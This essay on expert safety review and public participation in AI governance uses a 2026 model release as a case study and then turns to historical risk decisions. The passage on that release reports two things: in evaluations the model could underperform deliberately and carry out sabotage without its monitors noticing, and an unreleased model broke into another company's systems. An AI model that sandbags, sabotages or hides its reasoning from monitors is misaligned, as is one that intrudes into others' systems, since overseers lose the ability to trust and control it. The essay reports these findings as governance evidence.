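# Expert safety oversight and public participation in AI governance

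## What are expert safety review and public participation?

Expert safety review and public participation are two ways to bring knowledge and opinion into decisions about artificial intelligence. In an expert safety review, specialists assess what an AI system can do, how it might cause harm and whether its safeguards work. Public participation is any organised way for people outside government, industry and the expert community to influence a decision. Roughly speaking, experts establish facts, while the public says what it values and which risks it will accept. AI companies run versions of both, and the European Union and the United Nations have each set up separate bodies for experts and for wider interests.

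### One decision: the release of GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released a model called GPT-6 Astra. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. The term comes from the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

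OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports the results of tests of whether Astra fitted that description. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model turns known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did far better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two new flaws during the test. In assessments led by specialists, it broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model at the Critical level.

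A second group of tests concerned the safeguards. In one, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol. Another tempted the models to attack the security systems around a task instead of solving it. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra in none. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on release day, reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that the company's monitors read. When testers told Astra to evade those monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes carry out sabotage unnoticed.

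This technical evidence doesn't settle whether to release the model. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", but it attaches no probability to "sufficiently". The company counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Somebody had to decide that 91.5%, together with the other layers of protection, was enough, and that better behaviour in most tests outweighed being less able to see the model's reasoning. The safeguards also interrupt some legitimate security work, so somebody had to weigh protection from attackers against inconvenience to defenders. The definition of severe harm is also a choice, since an attack that cost 20 billion dollars would fall below the economic threshold (the company says that other parts of its safety work cover lesser harms).

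Some industries express this kind of choice as a risk threshold, a level of estimated risk above which an action is not allowed. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of an expert meeting at the AI Action Summit, gives the example of the US aviation regulator, which limits the probability of failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can estimate whether an aircraft meets that limit, but they cannot calculate whether the limit should be one in a billion or one in a hundred million. Participants at the meeting acknowledged that setting a threshold means deciding "how safe is safe enough?" and therefore involves many value judgements, which a precise number can hide.

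Findings and judgements are hard to separate in practice. OpenAI describes even the finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold as partly a "holistic judgment", because someone must decide how far to trust each test. And people can hardly say whether they accept a risk until someone describes it to them.

### Who the experts are

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* assigns a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders to assess the remaining risk and recommend whether a model is "safe enough to deploy", so the same people answer both the technical question and the value question. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. These arrangements date from April 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that the company was rewriting the framework after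 another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

An expert advisory body is a standing group of people, chosen for their knowledge, who advise a government, a company or an international organisation. The Safety Advisory Group is an internal example. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, has a much more public advisory panel, to which twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, with full discretion over its content. It informs policymakers but makes no specific policy recommendations, as Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources notes on its page *International AI safety report 2026*.

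Third-party evaluators do more hands-on work. They are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its safety claims. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four of them (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began examining the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from the inside in November 2026. Such evaluators may see far more than an advisory panel does, but they usually depend on the developer for access. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI uses outside testers if it decides that a release warrants it and such testing is available.

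A regulator is a public authority that can scrutinize a company without being invited. It has legal powers, such as the power to demand information or impose penalties, and a company that disagrees with it has to go to court. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the legal requirements now emerging in California and the European Union. Regulators employ experts, listen to advisory bodies and sometimes hire evaluators, so the same specialist may work in any of these roles. Her role determines whether anyone has to act on what she knows.

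### Who speaks for the public

Four quite different things go by the name of public participation, and officials and companies often use the words loosely.

In an open consultation, a government or company publishes a question or a draft and invites anyone to respond. Participants choose themselves, so people with time, money or a strong interest tend to dominate, and some are professionals in the field while others know nothing about it. Brazil made heavy use of this method for its AI bill. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) describes a commission that held meetings, seminars and public hearings over more than 240 days, and a Senate committee that later took in 85 amendments. She finds it unclear how much the contributions influenced the text, and notes that Brazil had no panel of ordinary citizens.

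In opinion polling, the pollster selects a sample that resembles the population and asks everyone the same questions. This corrects the bias of consultation towards vocal and organised people, who are more likely to volunteer, but most respondents answer on the spot, using what they already know. Technology companies use variants, such as asking users to vote on preset questions or to choose which of two chatbot replies they prefer. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, object that adding up preferences identifies what the majority wants and may miss a serious threat that only a minority experiences.

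A stakeholder body consists of organised interests such as companies, trade unions, consumer groups and campaigners. Usually the organisation that wants the advice appoints the body's members or invites groups to nominate them. These representatives tend to know their subject well, and they speak for their group's members or cause. The EU's Advisory Forum on the AI Act is one example. Industry often holds some of the seats, so such a body is only partly a form of public participation, and including a consumer group does not replace involving consumers themselves.

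A citizens' assembly is a group of residents chosen by lot (sortition), usually with adjustments so that the group matches the population in age, sex, region and education. Members start out knowing no more than poll respondents do, but they then hear from experts, question them, debate among themselves and write recommendations. For its 2019 climate convention, France drew 150 people by lot and balanced the group on six characteristics, Ter-Minassian reports. They met for seven sessions over several months, with help from legal and technical experts, and were paid for their time. An assembly's members give informed opinions, but few people take part, and everyone else has to trust that the members resemble them.

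A deliberative poll falls between a poll and an assembly. Researchers survey a random sample, give it balanced briefings and time for discussion, and then repeat the survey, usually alongside a control group that gets no briefing. This measures how opinions shift, whereas an assembly produces proposals. Company exercises often blend the types. Anthropic recruited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its AI model, Claude. Cohen and Suzor count this among the deliberative experiments, though voting on statements is also much like a poll. They add two warnings that apply even to a well-run assembly. The people affected by a general-purpose model keep growing in number and changing, so nobody can say exactly whom the sample should represent. And a company that sets the agenda can leave out awkward questions.

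### Arnstein's ladder

None of these labels indicates how much the participants' views count. The best-known tool for judging that is *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969), which sorts participation into eight rungs according to how much power residents have over the outcome. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation in Model Cities, a US federal programme to rebuild poor neighbourhoods, and she based the ladder on what she had seen there and in similar programmes.

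| Rung | What happens | An example from Arnstein |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme or institution themselves | A farmers' cooperative in Alabama with an elected board |
| 7. Delegated power | Residents hold most of the seats, or a veto, on a particular plan | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation with 11 of 21 board seats and the job of writing the plan |
| 6. Partnership | Residents and officials share decisions under rules that neither can change alone | Philadelphia residents with 5 of 11 seats and a right to review every plan before it reaches the city council |
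| 5. Placation | Residents advise and officials decide | A few hand-picked poor residents on a board that can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | Officials ask for opinions and promise nothing | A show of hands on whether a neighbourhood would like a health clinic |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way | An official in Providence who met a complaint about unfairly placed playgrounds with talk of costs per square foot |
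| 2. Therapy | Officials treat the participants as the problem | Child-care classes for a father whose baby had died after a hospital sent it home |
| 1. Manipulation | Officials use residents to lend a plan respectability | Citizen committees at which officials did the advising |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder of citizen participation non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. Most Model Cities programmes stood at placation, the highest rung of tokenism, or lower. About 15 of the first 75 cities came to share significant power, and angry residents forced the change in all but one of them.

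She acknowledged that the ladder is a simplification "designed to be provocative", that describing real life might take 150 rungs, and that neither the powerful nor the powerless are a single bloc. She also granted that the arguments against full community control, including higher cost and lower efficiency, deserve to be taken seriously.

Another limit of the ladder for AI is that it measures power but not knowledge. A quick poll and a months-long assembly occupy much the same rung if a minister is free to ignore both. Yet Arnstein's own cases show how much knowledge matters. Surveys repeatedly found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds above all, but she suspected they would have answered differently if they had known that free health insurance was possible. In Denver, it was the planners who lacked knowledge. They assumed that residents needed lessons in how to shop, until the residents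 explained that the overpriced local stores were also the ones that gave credit and cashed their cheques. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. Partnership works best, she wrote, when residents have the money to hire and fire their own technical experts.

### Advice and binding power

For AI, the most important division on the ladder is between the fifth and sixth rungs. Participants on the first five rungs can only advise decision-makers, who may disregard their advice, while those on the sixth rung and above have votes, a veto or full control, which makes their input at least partly binding. OECD's *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle* makes the same distinction between "consultative engagement" and "governance authority", and criticizes policy frameworks for often conflating the two. It cites a review of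 80 participatory AI projects, the vast majority of which consulted communities on narrow details of implementation.

Experts, too, may advise without having the power to decide. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides, so despite its technical knowledge, the group has roughly the same formal power as residents on a placation board. Advice can still carry great weight, and a decision-maker may follow it every time. The extent to which advice demonstrably changes a decision is called uptake. Formal power is easy to determine from a charter, but establishing uptake requires evidence of what the decision-maker would otherwise have done.

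People can also influence decisions they had no part in making. Cohen and Suzor stress the power to contest decisions afterwards, through courts, ombudsmen or organised protest, and argue that consultations and assemblies controlled by a company need this power as a backstop.

### Two sources of legitimacy

A decision is legitimate, in the sense used here, if people have good reason to accept it even when they would have chosen otherwise. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two kinds of argument for accepting a decision: that people had a say and those in power responded to it (input), and that the decision works well and serves the people who live under it (output). For Astra, output legitimacy depends on what happens after the release, for instance whether criminals mount worse attacks and whether defenders repair flaws faster. Input legitimacy depends on whether the people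 who might suffer those attacks had any part in the decision. OpenAI's 2025 framework provides for advice from academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, but its process for approving a release includes no step for the public. The public has a say indirectly, through any laws that elected representatives have passed.

Schmidt and Wood (2019) explain in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy* that scholars often assume participation (input) and good results (output) can each make up for a shortage of the other. Good results may excuse a lack of participation, and voters may forgive bad results from a policy they approved. Schmidt and Wood add a third standard, throughput, which is whether the process between input and output is accountable, transparent, inclusive and open. Even an excellent process cannot make up for bad results or a lack of participation, but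 an opaque one can discredit a decision that would otherwise have met both standards.

### The AI lifecycle

A developer decides to build an AI system, designs it (which includes choosing the data), trains it, tests it and releases it. The system is then used and monitored, and the developer may update it many times before it is withdrawn. Questions of acceptable risk can arise at any of these stages. In the summer of 2026, for example, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, before there was a finished model to release.

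## Who should decide how safe is safe enough?

When OpenAI released Astra, a small group of company leaders decided how much risk everyone else would run. Specialists could claim a better right to make that decision because they know more about what such a model can do, and the public could claim one because they have to live with the results. Philosophers and sociologists developed both claims long before anyone applied them to AI, often in arguments about nuclear power, weapons and toxic chemicals.

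### The case for experts

Plato thought that philosophers should rule, because governing well takes knowledge that most people lack. The political scientist Robert Dahl called this idea guardianship and examined it at length, although he supported democracy. In an essay drawn from his book on the control of nuclear weapons, Dahl asks whether public affairs have become so complex that a specially trained elite should manage them. Such guardians would need to know how to bring about the results they want (instrumental knowledge) and which results are good for the public (moral knowledge). They would also need virtue, meaning the will and ability to pursue the public good.

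Someone who can measure a model's hacking skills has instrumental knowledge, but she may not know how much damage from hackers is worth accepting in return for better software. In *Democracy and its critics*, Dahl (1989) argues that every policy judgement takes both kinds of knowledge, so technical skill alone qualifies nobody to govern. He also doubts that an elite would do what it knew to be right unless the people controlled it, and argues that only the people could say who belonged to the elite. In *The democracy and substantive justice*, Shaveko (2024) disputes these objections to rule by an elite, arguing that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of than others.

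Even if wise guardians exist, citizens still have to identify them. *Authority and Expertise*, a paper in political philosophy, argues that obeying an expert only helps people who find it easier than weighing the reasons themselves. In a society with many different values, citizens will either have no reason to obey experts as a policy or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert gains general authority. This argument applies well to AI, since eminent researchers disagree about whether advanced systems could cause a catastrophe at all. It has less force against experts with a narrow job. Medicine and climate science have settled ways of deciding who is competent, and a patient can trust her doctor about a drug's side effects without giving up her say in political decisions.

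Ter-Minassian bases her case for expert leadership on how science works. Drawing on the physicist Étienne Klein, she argues that testing rather than voting can establish scientific facts, and that the public often fails to see why scientists need uncertainty and debate. Misinformation makes this worse. Some popular accounts of AI exaggerate the threats and others promise too much, so citizens may demand rules against the wrong dangers. AI also develops faster than democracies deliberate. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its first warning about the model, while France's climate convention took months.

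Her example of experts rightly overriding public opinion, the COVID-19 lockdowns, is weaker than it looks. Epidemiologists could estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but they couldn't determine scientifically how many infections were worth preventing at the expense of a term of schooling, and politicians usually gave the orders. The point about speed is stronger, but it is mainly an argument against holding a public debate on each release. Citizens could debate a general limit on risk in advance, and experts could then apply it to each release within days.

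In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans defend experts on other grounds. They accept that politicians often have to act before scientists agree, and that technical decisions may need a wider circle of participants to be legitimate. But they worry that the campaign for wider participation left no grounds for limiting who takes part, which they call the problem of extension. They propose to set the limit by what people know. Someone with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while someone with interactional expertise can discuss it competently with the people who do. People can gain either kind through experience, without formal qualifications. Depending on the question, this test calls for more public involvement or less.

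### The case for the public

Daniel Fiorino, then a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), argued for public participation. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Fiorino (1989) complains that researchers tested ways of explaining risks to the public but hardly studied how the public might communicate its own views. In a much-cited article a year later, he gave three reasons for letting ordinary people take part in decisions about environmental risk. The normative reason is that rule by technical specialists conflicts with democratic ideals. The instrumental reason is that participation makes decisions more legitimate and leads to better results. The substantive reason is that ordinary people judge risks as soundly as experts do, and sometimes more soundly, partly because they consider things that a risk analyst may leave out, such as whether the institution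 in charge deserves their trust.

It matters which of these reasons a decision-maker accepts. The normative reason holds even if the public knows nothing that experts don't. A company that cared only about the instrumental reason could stop listening as soon as people stopped complaining. The substantive reason depends on evidence, and the best-known evidence comes from a study of sheep farmers.

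For *Misunderstood misunderstanding*, Wynne (1992) interviewed hill farmers in Cumbria, in northern England, about the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. In May 1986 thunderstorms left radioactive caesium on their land. Scientists at first called the effects negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists expected the ban to last about three weeks, but the government then extended it indefinitely. About 150 Cumbrian farms were still under restrictions when Wynne wrote. The scientists had based their forecast on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the sheep kept taking it in as they grazed.

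Scientists took up to two years to find this mistake, and knowing about sheep wouldn't have revealed it. But the farmers' knowledge did matter when scientists tested whether the mineral bentonite would lock up the caesium. The scientists fenced sheep into plots on the hillside, and the farmers warned that animals used to roaming open hills would waste behind fences and ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, and later quietly abandoned the experiment for the reasons the farmers had given. Officials also advised farmers to keep their sheep until the contamination fell, but those who did lost their compensation because they hadn't sold within the prescribed period.

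Wynne argues that people judge scientific advice partly by the record of the institutions behind it. The farmers he studied lived near the Windscale nuclear site, where the authorities had concealed much about a 1957 reactor fire. This gave them reasons for distrust that a clearer explanation of caesium would not have removed.

Collins and Evans draw a narrower lesson from the same story. In their terms the farmers were experts without certificates, so the case supports consulting people with relevant experience, not necessarily the public at large. The security workers whose legitimate tasks Astra's safeguards interrupt have this kind of knowledge about the model, while a citizen chosen by lot probably doesn't.

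The political theorist Hélène Landemore thinks that ordinary citizens also contribute variety. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), she draws on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones. The best tend to think alike, so they get stuck at the same point. In a varied group, someone can usually improve on the solution that stopped the others. However, the theorem assumes that everyone has some competence and ranks the solutions in the same order. It therefore suits a search for software flaws better than a choice of risk limit, because people who disagree about acceptable risk rank the options differently.

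LSE's *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?* identifies a further danger in such arguments. If democracy is justified by reaching the right decisions, that justification fails wherever a few experts would decide better. The political theorist Samuel Bagg finds the critics of the "wisdom of the multitude" more convincing so far, because they have extensive evidence of what citizens don't know, while its defenders rely mostly on analogies and formal results. He defends democracy on practical grounds instead, because power in the hands of ordinary citizens makes it harder for an elite to capture the state. A similar worry applies to a company that judges the safety of a release it profits from.

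### Why a risk threshold contains a value judgement

The arguments so far concern who should have authority over a whole decision. The philosopher Richard Rudner showed how to divide a decision into parts. *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) begins with the fact that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. An inspector should be much surer that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they considered that sure enough.

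Simple arithmetic makes his point exact. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit B if all goes well and a loss L if it doesn't, that the probability of harm is p, and that holding the model back brings neither. On average, a release is then worth:

(1 − p) × B − p × L

This is above zero only if p is less than B / (B + L), the risk threshold. If the loss would be 9 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 10%. If it would be 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%, and at 999 times it is 0.1%. So the developer must be more than 90%, 99% or 99.9% sure that the release will do no harm. The table gives the average value of a release for two estimates of p.

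| Loss if things go wrong | Risk threshold | Value of release if p is 0.5% | Value of release if p is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9B | 10% | +0.95B | +0.80B |
| 99B | 1% | +0.50B | −1.00B |
| 999B | 0.1% | −4.00B | −19.00B |

Suppose everyone agrees the loss would be 99B, but one team of evaluators puts the probability of harm at 0.5% and another at 2%. Release would be justified under the lower estimate but not the higher one. A public vote couldn't show which team is right, though further tests might.

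Both teams could settle on 2% while some citizens think the loss would be 9 times the benefit and others think it would be 99 times. These citizens may agree on every fact about what would happen and still disagree about how bad it would be. The release would seem worthwhile to the first group and reckless to the second, and further testing of the model would not resolve their disagreement.

Some disagreements about risk don't affect the decision. If the loss would be 999B, a 0.5% chance and a 2% chance of it are both far too high, and nobody needs to spend months finding out which is correct. It is worth checking whether a dispute could change the decision before convening a panel of experts or citizens to settle it.

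### Where the formula breaks down

The formula needs a value for p, and often nobody has a reliable one. Insurers can count car crashes, but there is no such record for a kind of model that didn't exist last year. An expert may be able to say only that the probability is between 0.1% and 5%. If the threshold is 1%, that range doesn't show whether the risk is acceptable. Somebody has to decide whether to use the middle of the range, use its upper end, or forbid the release until the developer can narrow the range. Some versions of the precautionary principle require the last option, because they make whoever proposes a risky activity prove that it is safe. This is also a value judgement, since it treats a needless delay as a lesser mistake than an avoidable disaster.

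The formula also handles irreversible harm poorly, because it compares releasing a model now with never releasing it and leaves out waiting. Take a loss of 99B and a probability of 0.5%, for which the table favours release. Suppose that a year's delay would reduce the benefit by a tenth, and that tests during that year would show for certain whether the model was safe. Waiting would then be worth 0.995 × 0.9B, or about 0.90B, compared with 0.50B for releasing at once. Waiting would be better even though the risk is below the threshold, because the developer can still release the model next year but can't undo a catastrophe. Real tests leave some doubt, which makes waiting less valuable. And if people regard a loss such as human extinction as infinitely bad, the threshold drops to zero. The formula then rules out releasing any model that carries such a risk, even one that might have prevented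 a different catastrophe.

A risk threshold for each release also does little to limit the combined risk of many. If a regulator allowed fifty models, each with an independent 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 39%.

The last difficulty is that the formula adds up everyone's gains and losses. For a person who gets none of the benefit, B is zero, so her own threshold is also zero and even a small risk exceeds it. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by the US National Research Council, discusses several such disputes. According to its chapter *Deliberation*, many people in Nevada thought it unfair for the government to single out their state, which had no nuclear power plants, as the potential site for the nation's nuclear waste.

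The National Academies chapter *Judgment in the Risk Decision Process* describes Chester, Pennsylvania, a largely poor and African American city that already had two oil refineries and a waste incinerator. When a company wanted to add a plant for cleaning contaminated soil, the state offered to estimate how much extra risk it would bring. Community representatives replied that the city already bore more than its share of toxic exposure. An estimate of the added risk alone could not have addressed that complaint, however low the figure. The EPA's regional office eventually agreed to study the city's pollution as a whole.

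### Can experts keep to the facts?

The formula seems to offer a neat division of labour, in which experts estimate p, the public decides how much the benefits and losses matter, and the rest is calculation. In 1983 the US National Research Council drew a similar distinction between risk assessment, the scientific part, and risk management, the choice of what to do about the risk. Fiorino recounts that the EPA built its approach on that distinction while recognising that scientific assumptions could greatly affect the results. The separation helps by requiring scientists to give reasons for their factual claims and making it harder for officials to pass off a policy choice as a finding.

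L mixes fact and value, because economists can forecast what a cyberattack would cost even if they can't say how much weight its victims deserve. p is also less purely factual than it looks. Some philosophers told Rudner that scientists should just report the probability and let others decide what to do. He replied that anyone who reports a probability of 2% has accepted a hypothesis about the probability, and so has already judged the evidence for it to be strong enough. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), agrees with critics of Rudner's argument but thinks its conclusion holds for scientists who advise policymakers, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. OpenAI's staff, for instance, had to turn many test results into a verdict on whether Astra was Critical.

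Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), found such judgements much earlier in the scientific process. Inductive risk, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her main example is research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they dosed rats for two years and then looked for liver tumours. An expert working for the EPA re-examined the slides in 1980, as did a team funded by the paper industry in 1990, and the three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists on the 1990 team couldn't agree on how to classify the growths, so they took majority votes. Their reading led Maine to relax its regulation.

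Pathologists who call every doubtful growth cancerous will cause false alarms and impose needless costs on industry, while those who call every one harmless may leave people exposed to a poison. Pathologists can't tell from the slides which mistake is worse. By the time a regulator sees the number of tumours, they have already made that choice for her, probably without mentioning it. An evaluator testing an AI model faces much the same choice when deciding whether a break-in that needed one small hint counts as a success for the model.

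Douglas accepts that values have no bearing on whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but she thinks they matter in deciding how much evidence to demand, and which errors to risk, when mistakes would hurt people. In a later essay, *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005), she argues that the values used in scientific work for public policy should reflect the public's, which would give citizens some influence over how experts arrive at p.

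In *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies* (2003), her reply to Collins and Evans, Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics at Harvard, argues that values enter before experts estimate anything, because somebody has to define the problem before anyone can say which experts are relevant. The public therefore needs a chance to challenge the questions officials put to experts, as well as the answers. Her argument is part of a broader view, which Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) summarise in *The Last Vote* as the idea that technological systems and political institutions shape each other.

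The National Academies give examples that support her objection. In the 1970s, analysts compared the risks of coal and nuclear power without considering whether the country could slow the growth of its demand for electricity. In California, officials studied the health risks of spraying the insecticide malathion against the Mediterranean fruit fly. They assumed that the flies had only just arrived and that spraying would get rid of them. Some critics believed that the flies had settled there permanently. If they were right, spraying wouldn't eradicate the flies, so even an accurate estimate of malathion's dangers would have been of little use, and the state should have been studying biological pest control.

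*Science, Values, & Risk* notes that different ways of counting deaths can make the same technology look more or less risky. If a mine halves its workforce while its output and its number of fatal accidents stay the same, the rate of fatal accidents per worker doubles but the rate per tonne doesn't change.

This undermines the idea that the public can wait until the experts have finished before adding its values. It doesn't turn facts into opinions, since caesium stays mobile in peat whatever anyone thinks about farmers or nuclear power.

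### Analysis and deliberation

*Understanding Risk* proposed combining analysis with deliberation, an approach that doesn't depend on a clean split. Analysis answers factual questions with rigorous, repeatable methods that an expert community can check. Deliberation is any process in which people exchange views, consider evidence, negotiate and try to persuade each other. Scientists deliberate too, for instance when they review each other's papers, and local people can supply facts. The National Academies recommend using both at every step, from defining the problem to summarising the results, with the option of going back when new information raises new questions.

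At Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State, a cleanup working group with a broad membership called for different analyses depending on whether people would later farm a given area. Technical staff could have measured the contamination by themselves, but they needed to know how the land would be used before they could say how much contamination mattered.

To apply the procedure to the release of an AI model, participants would first discuss what counts as harm and which alternatives to compare, such as a delay or a release to a few trusted users. Specialists would then estimate the risks of each alternative. In a second discussion, the participants would find out whether they still disagreed about p or about L. If they disagreed about p, more testing might help. If they disagreed about L, they would have to bargain or vote.

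The National Academies say an agency should begin by asking how to involve people, rather than whether to. Their report criticises the habit of inviting comments only when most of the work is done, an approach known as "decide, announce, defend". They accept that routine decisions may need little discussion and that representatives can often speak for a larger group. Some representatives will need travel money or experts of their own to take part properly.

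This way of working takes time and money, and anyone who benefits from delay can keep demanding more analysis or discussion. Understanding a risk better also doesn't guarantee a better decision. The National Academies admit that nobody has carefully evaluated many of their examples or clearly defined success. Fiorino describes Dorothy Nelkin's research on disputes over a nuclear power plant in New York State and a new runway at Boston's airport. In both, expert advice clarified the technical choices but also increased the conflict, because people trusted whichever experts supported their side.

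Ter-Minassian suggests that governments could save time by relying more heavily on experts at first and bringing in the public gradually, as society comes to understand the technology. The public's role might grow as milestones are reached, such as a consensus on how to explain what models do or on basic ethical standards. Meanwhile, panels of experts and citizens would advise on rules, and officials would test them on a small scale before extending them.

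Her plan deals with the problem of speed, but it gives experts the most power at the stage when somebody has to define the problem. Experts would also announce when they had reached a consensus, so they would control when their own dominance ended. But she also observes in the same paper that many decisions about AI concern effects anyone can relate to, such as those on privacy and jobs. Citizens could start deliberating about these now, even if nobody can yet explain how the models work.

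## What happened when experts and citizens were combined on earlier questions?

The National Academies wanted experts and citizens to work together at every step of a decision about risk. Governments rarely do this, but some have divided the work in simpler ways. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked residents to check safety rules that scientists had written. In the 2010s the UK's fertility regulator had specialists study whether a new treatment was safe and separately asked the public whether it was acceptable. In 2019 France asked citizens to write climate policy with help from experts.

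### Citizens checking experts: recombinant DNA in Cambridge

Recombinant DNA is genetic material that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some recombinant DNA research because nobody knew whether microbes altered with it might be dangerous. In February 1975 biologists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how to resume the research. Some lawyers and journalists also attended.

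The summary statement of the Asilomar Conference sorted experiments into four levels of risk and matched each with precautions. At the lowest level, researchers had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat at the bench. At the highest, they had to work behind air locks and shower on the way out. Riskier experiments also needed bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory. The scientists agreed to put off a few kinds of experiment, such as copying the genes for toxins. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued guidelines based largely on these ideas, with containment levels from P1 to P4.

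By then Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) says the university announced a public meeting about it in a local newspaper's classified section, without mentioning recombinant DNA. Some of Harvard's own biologists objected, a Boston weekly ran a cover story, and Cambridge's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who liked picking fights with Harvard, called hearings. In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments, according to *Current Opinion*, by the left-wing scientists' group Science for the People. The council also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

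In a letter for the City of Cambridge (1976), the city manager, James Sullivan, explained how he had chosen the board. He picked residents from different walks of life, including a nun from a local hospital, a structural engineer, a nurse and a businessman who had once been mayor. He had decided against a panel of scientists because scientists were disagreeing about the hazards and he doubted he could find any without a fixed view. He had also rejected a mix of supporters, opponents and neutral members, since each side would spend its time trying to win over the neutrals. The board had some relevant expertise because one member was an infectious disease doctor, and it could hire consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports and laboratory plans.

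The members met twice a week for four months and heard both sides as a jury would, according to the local newspaper Cambridge Day (2026). They looked for proof "beyond all reasonable doubt" that the research would be safe for the city. In January 1977 they recommended that P3 research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with extra safeguards. *DNA, Eventually*, Dalton's report in Harvard's student newspaper, describes the most important one, a rule that all P3 experiments use a weakened strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. The board took this rule from a University of Michigan study. The biochemist Matthew Meselson thought the precaution strong enough for P4 work but still praised the board, as did the biologist George Wald, who was on the opposite side of the dispute.

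The council turned the recommendations into law. It banned P4 research and created a permanent city committee to oversee the universities' own safety committees. It also required those committees to include laboratory technicians and required workers to take safety training, according to the National Library of Medicine. The virologist David Baltimore complained that Cambridge now prohibited experiments that the NIH allowed.

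The rules made Cambridge more attractive to a biotechnology company, which neither side had expected. The NIH could set conditions only for research it funded, so private companies could ignore its guidelines, but they had to obey the city. When Biogen looked for a US site in 1980, it considered nearby towns, but residents there might still demand a ban. In Cambridge, according to an internal document, "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen's application also revealed that the city had repealed its DNA rules by mistake, and the company helped to revive them. The review board met again and discovered that leaky wooden sewer pipes, more than a century old, served many buildings around the site. Biogen confirmed that it would sterilise its waste before releasing it.

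Feldman and Lowe (2008), in *Consensus from Controversy*, argue that Cambridge's biosafety ordinance, then the strictest in the country, ended up anchoring the biotech industry there. One reason, according to MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025), is that banks financing a laboratory want to know that it will still have its permits in ten years. About 130 biotech companies hold permits in the city today. Many firms also wanted to be close to Harvard and MIT, so the ordinance isn't the only reason the industry is there, but it clearly didn't drive the industry away.

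### Separate tracks: mitochondrial donation in the UK

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own. Faults in that DNA can cause severe disease, which mothers pass on to their children. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the nuclear DNA from the mother's egg or embryo into a donor's, which has healthy mitochondria. The child then has DNA from three people. UK law prohibited this as a treatment unless Parliament passed new regulations.

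The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics, convened a panel of scientists to review the techniques. The panel reported in 2011, 2013 and 2014. It found no evidence that the techniques were unsafe, but asked for further experiments. Ministers also asked the HFEA to find out what the public thought.

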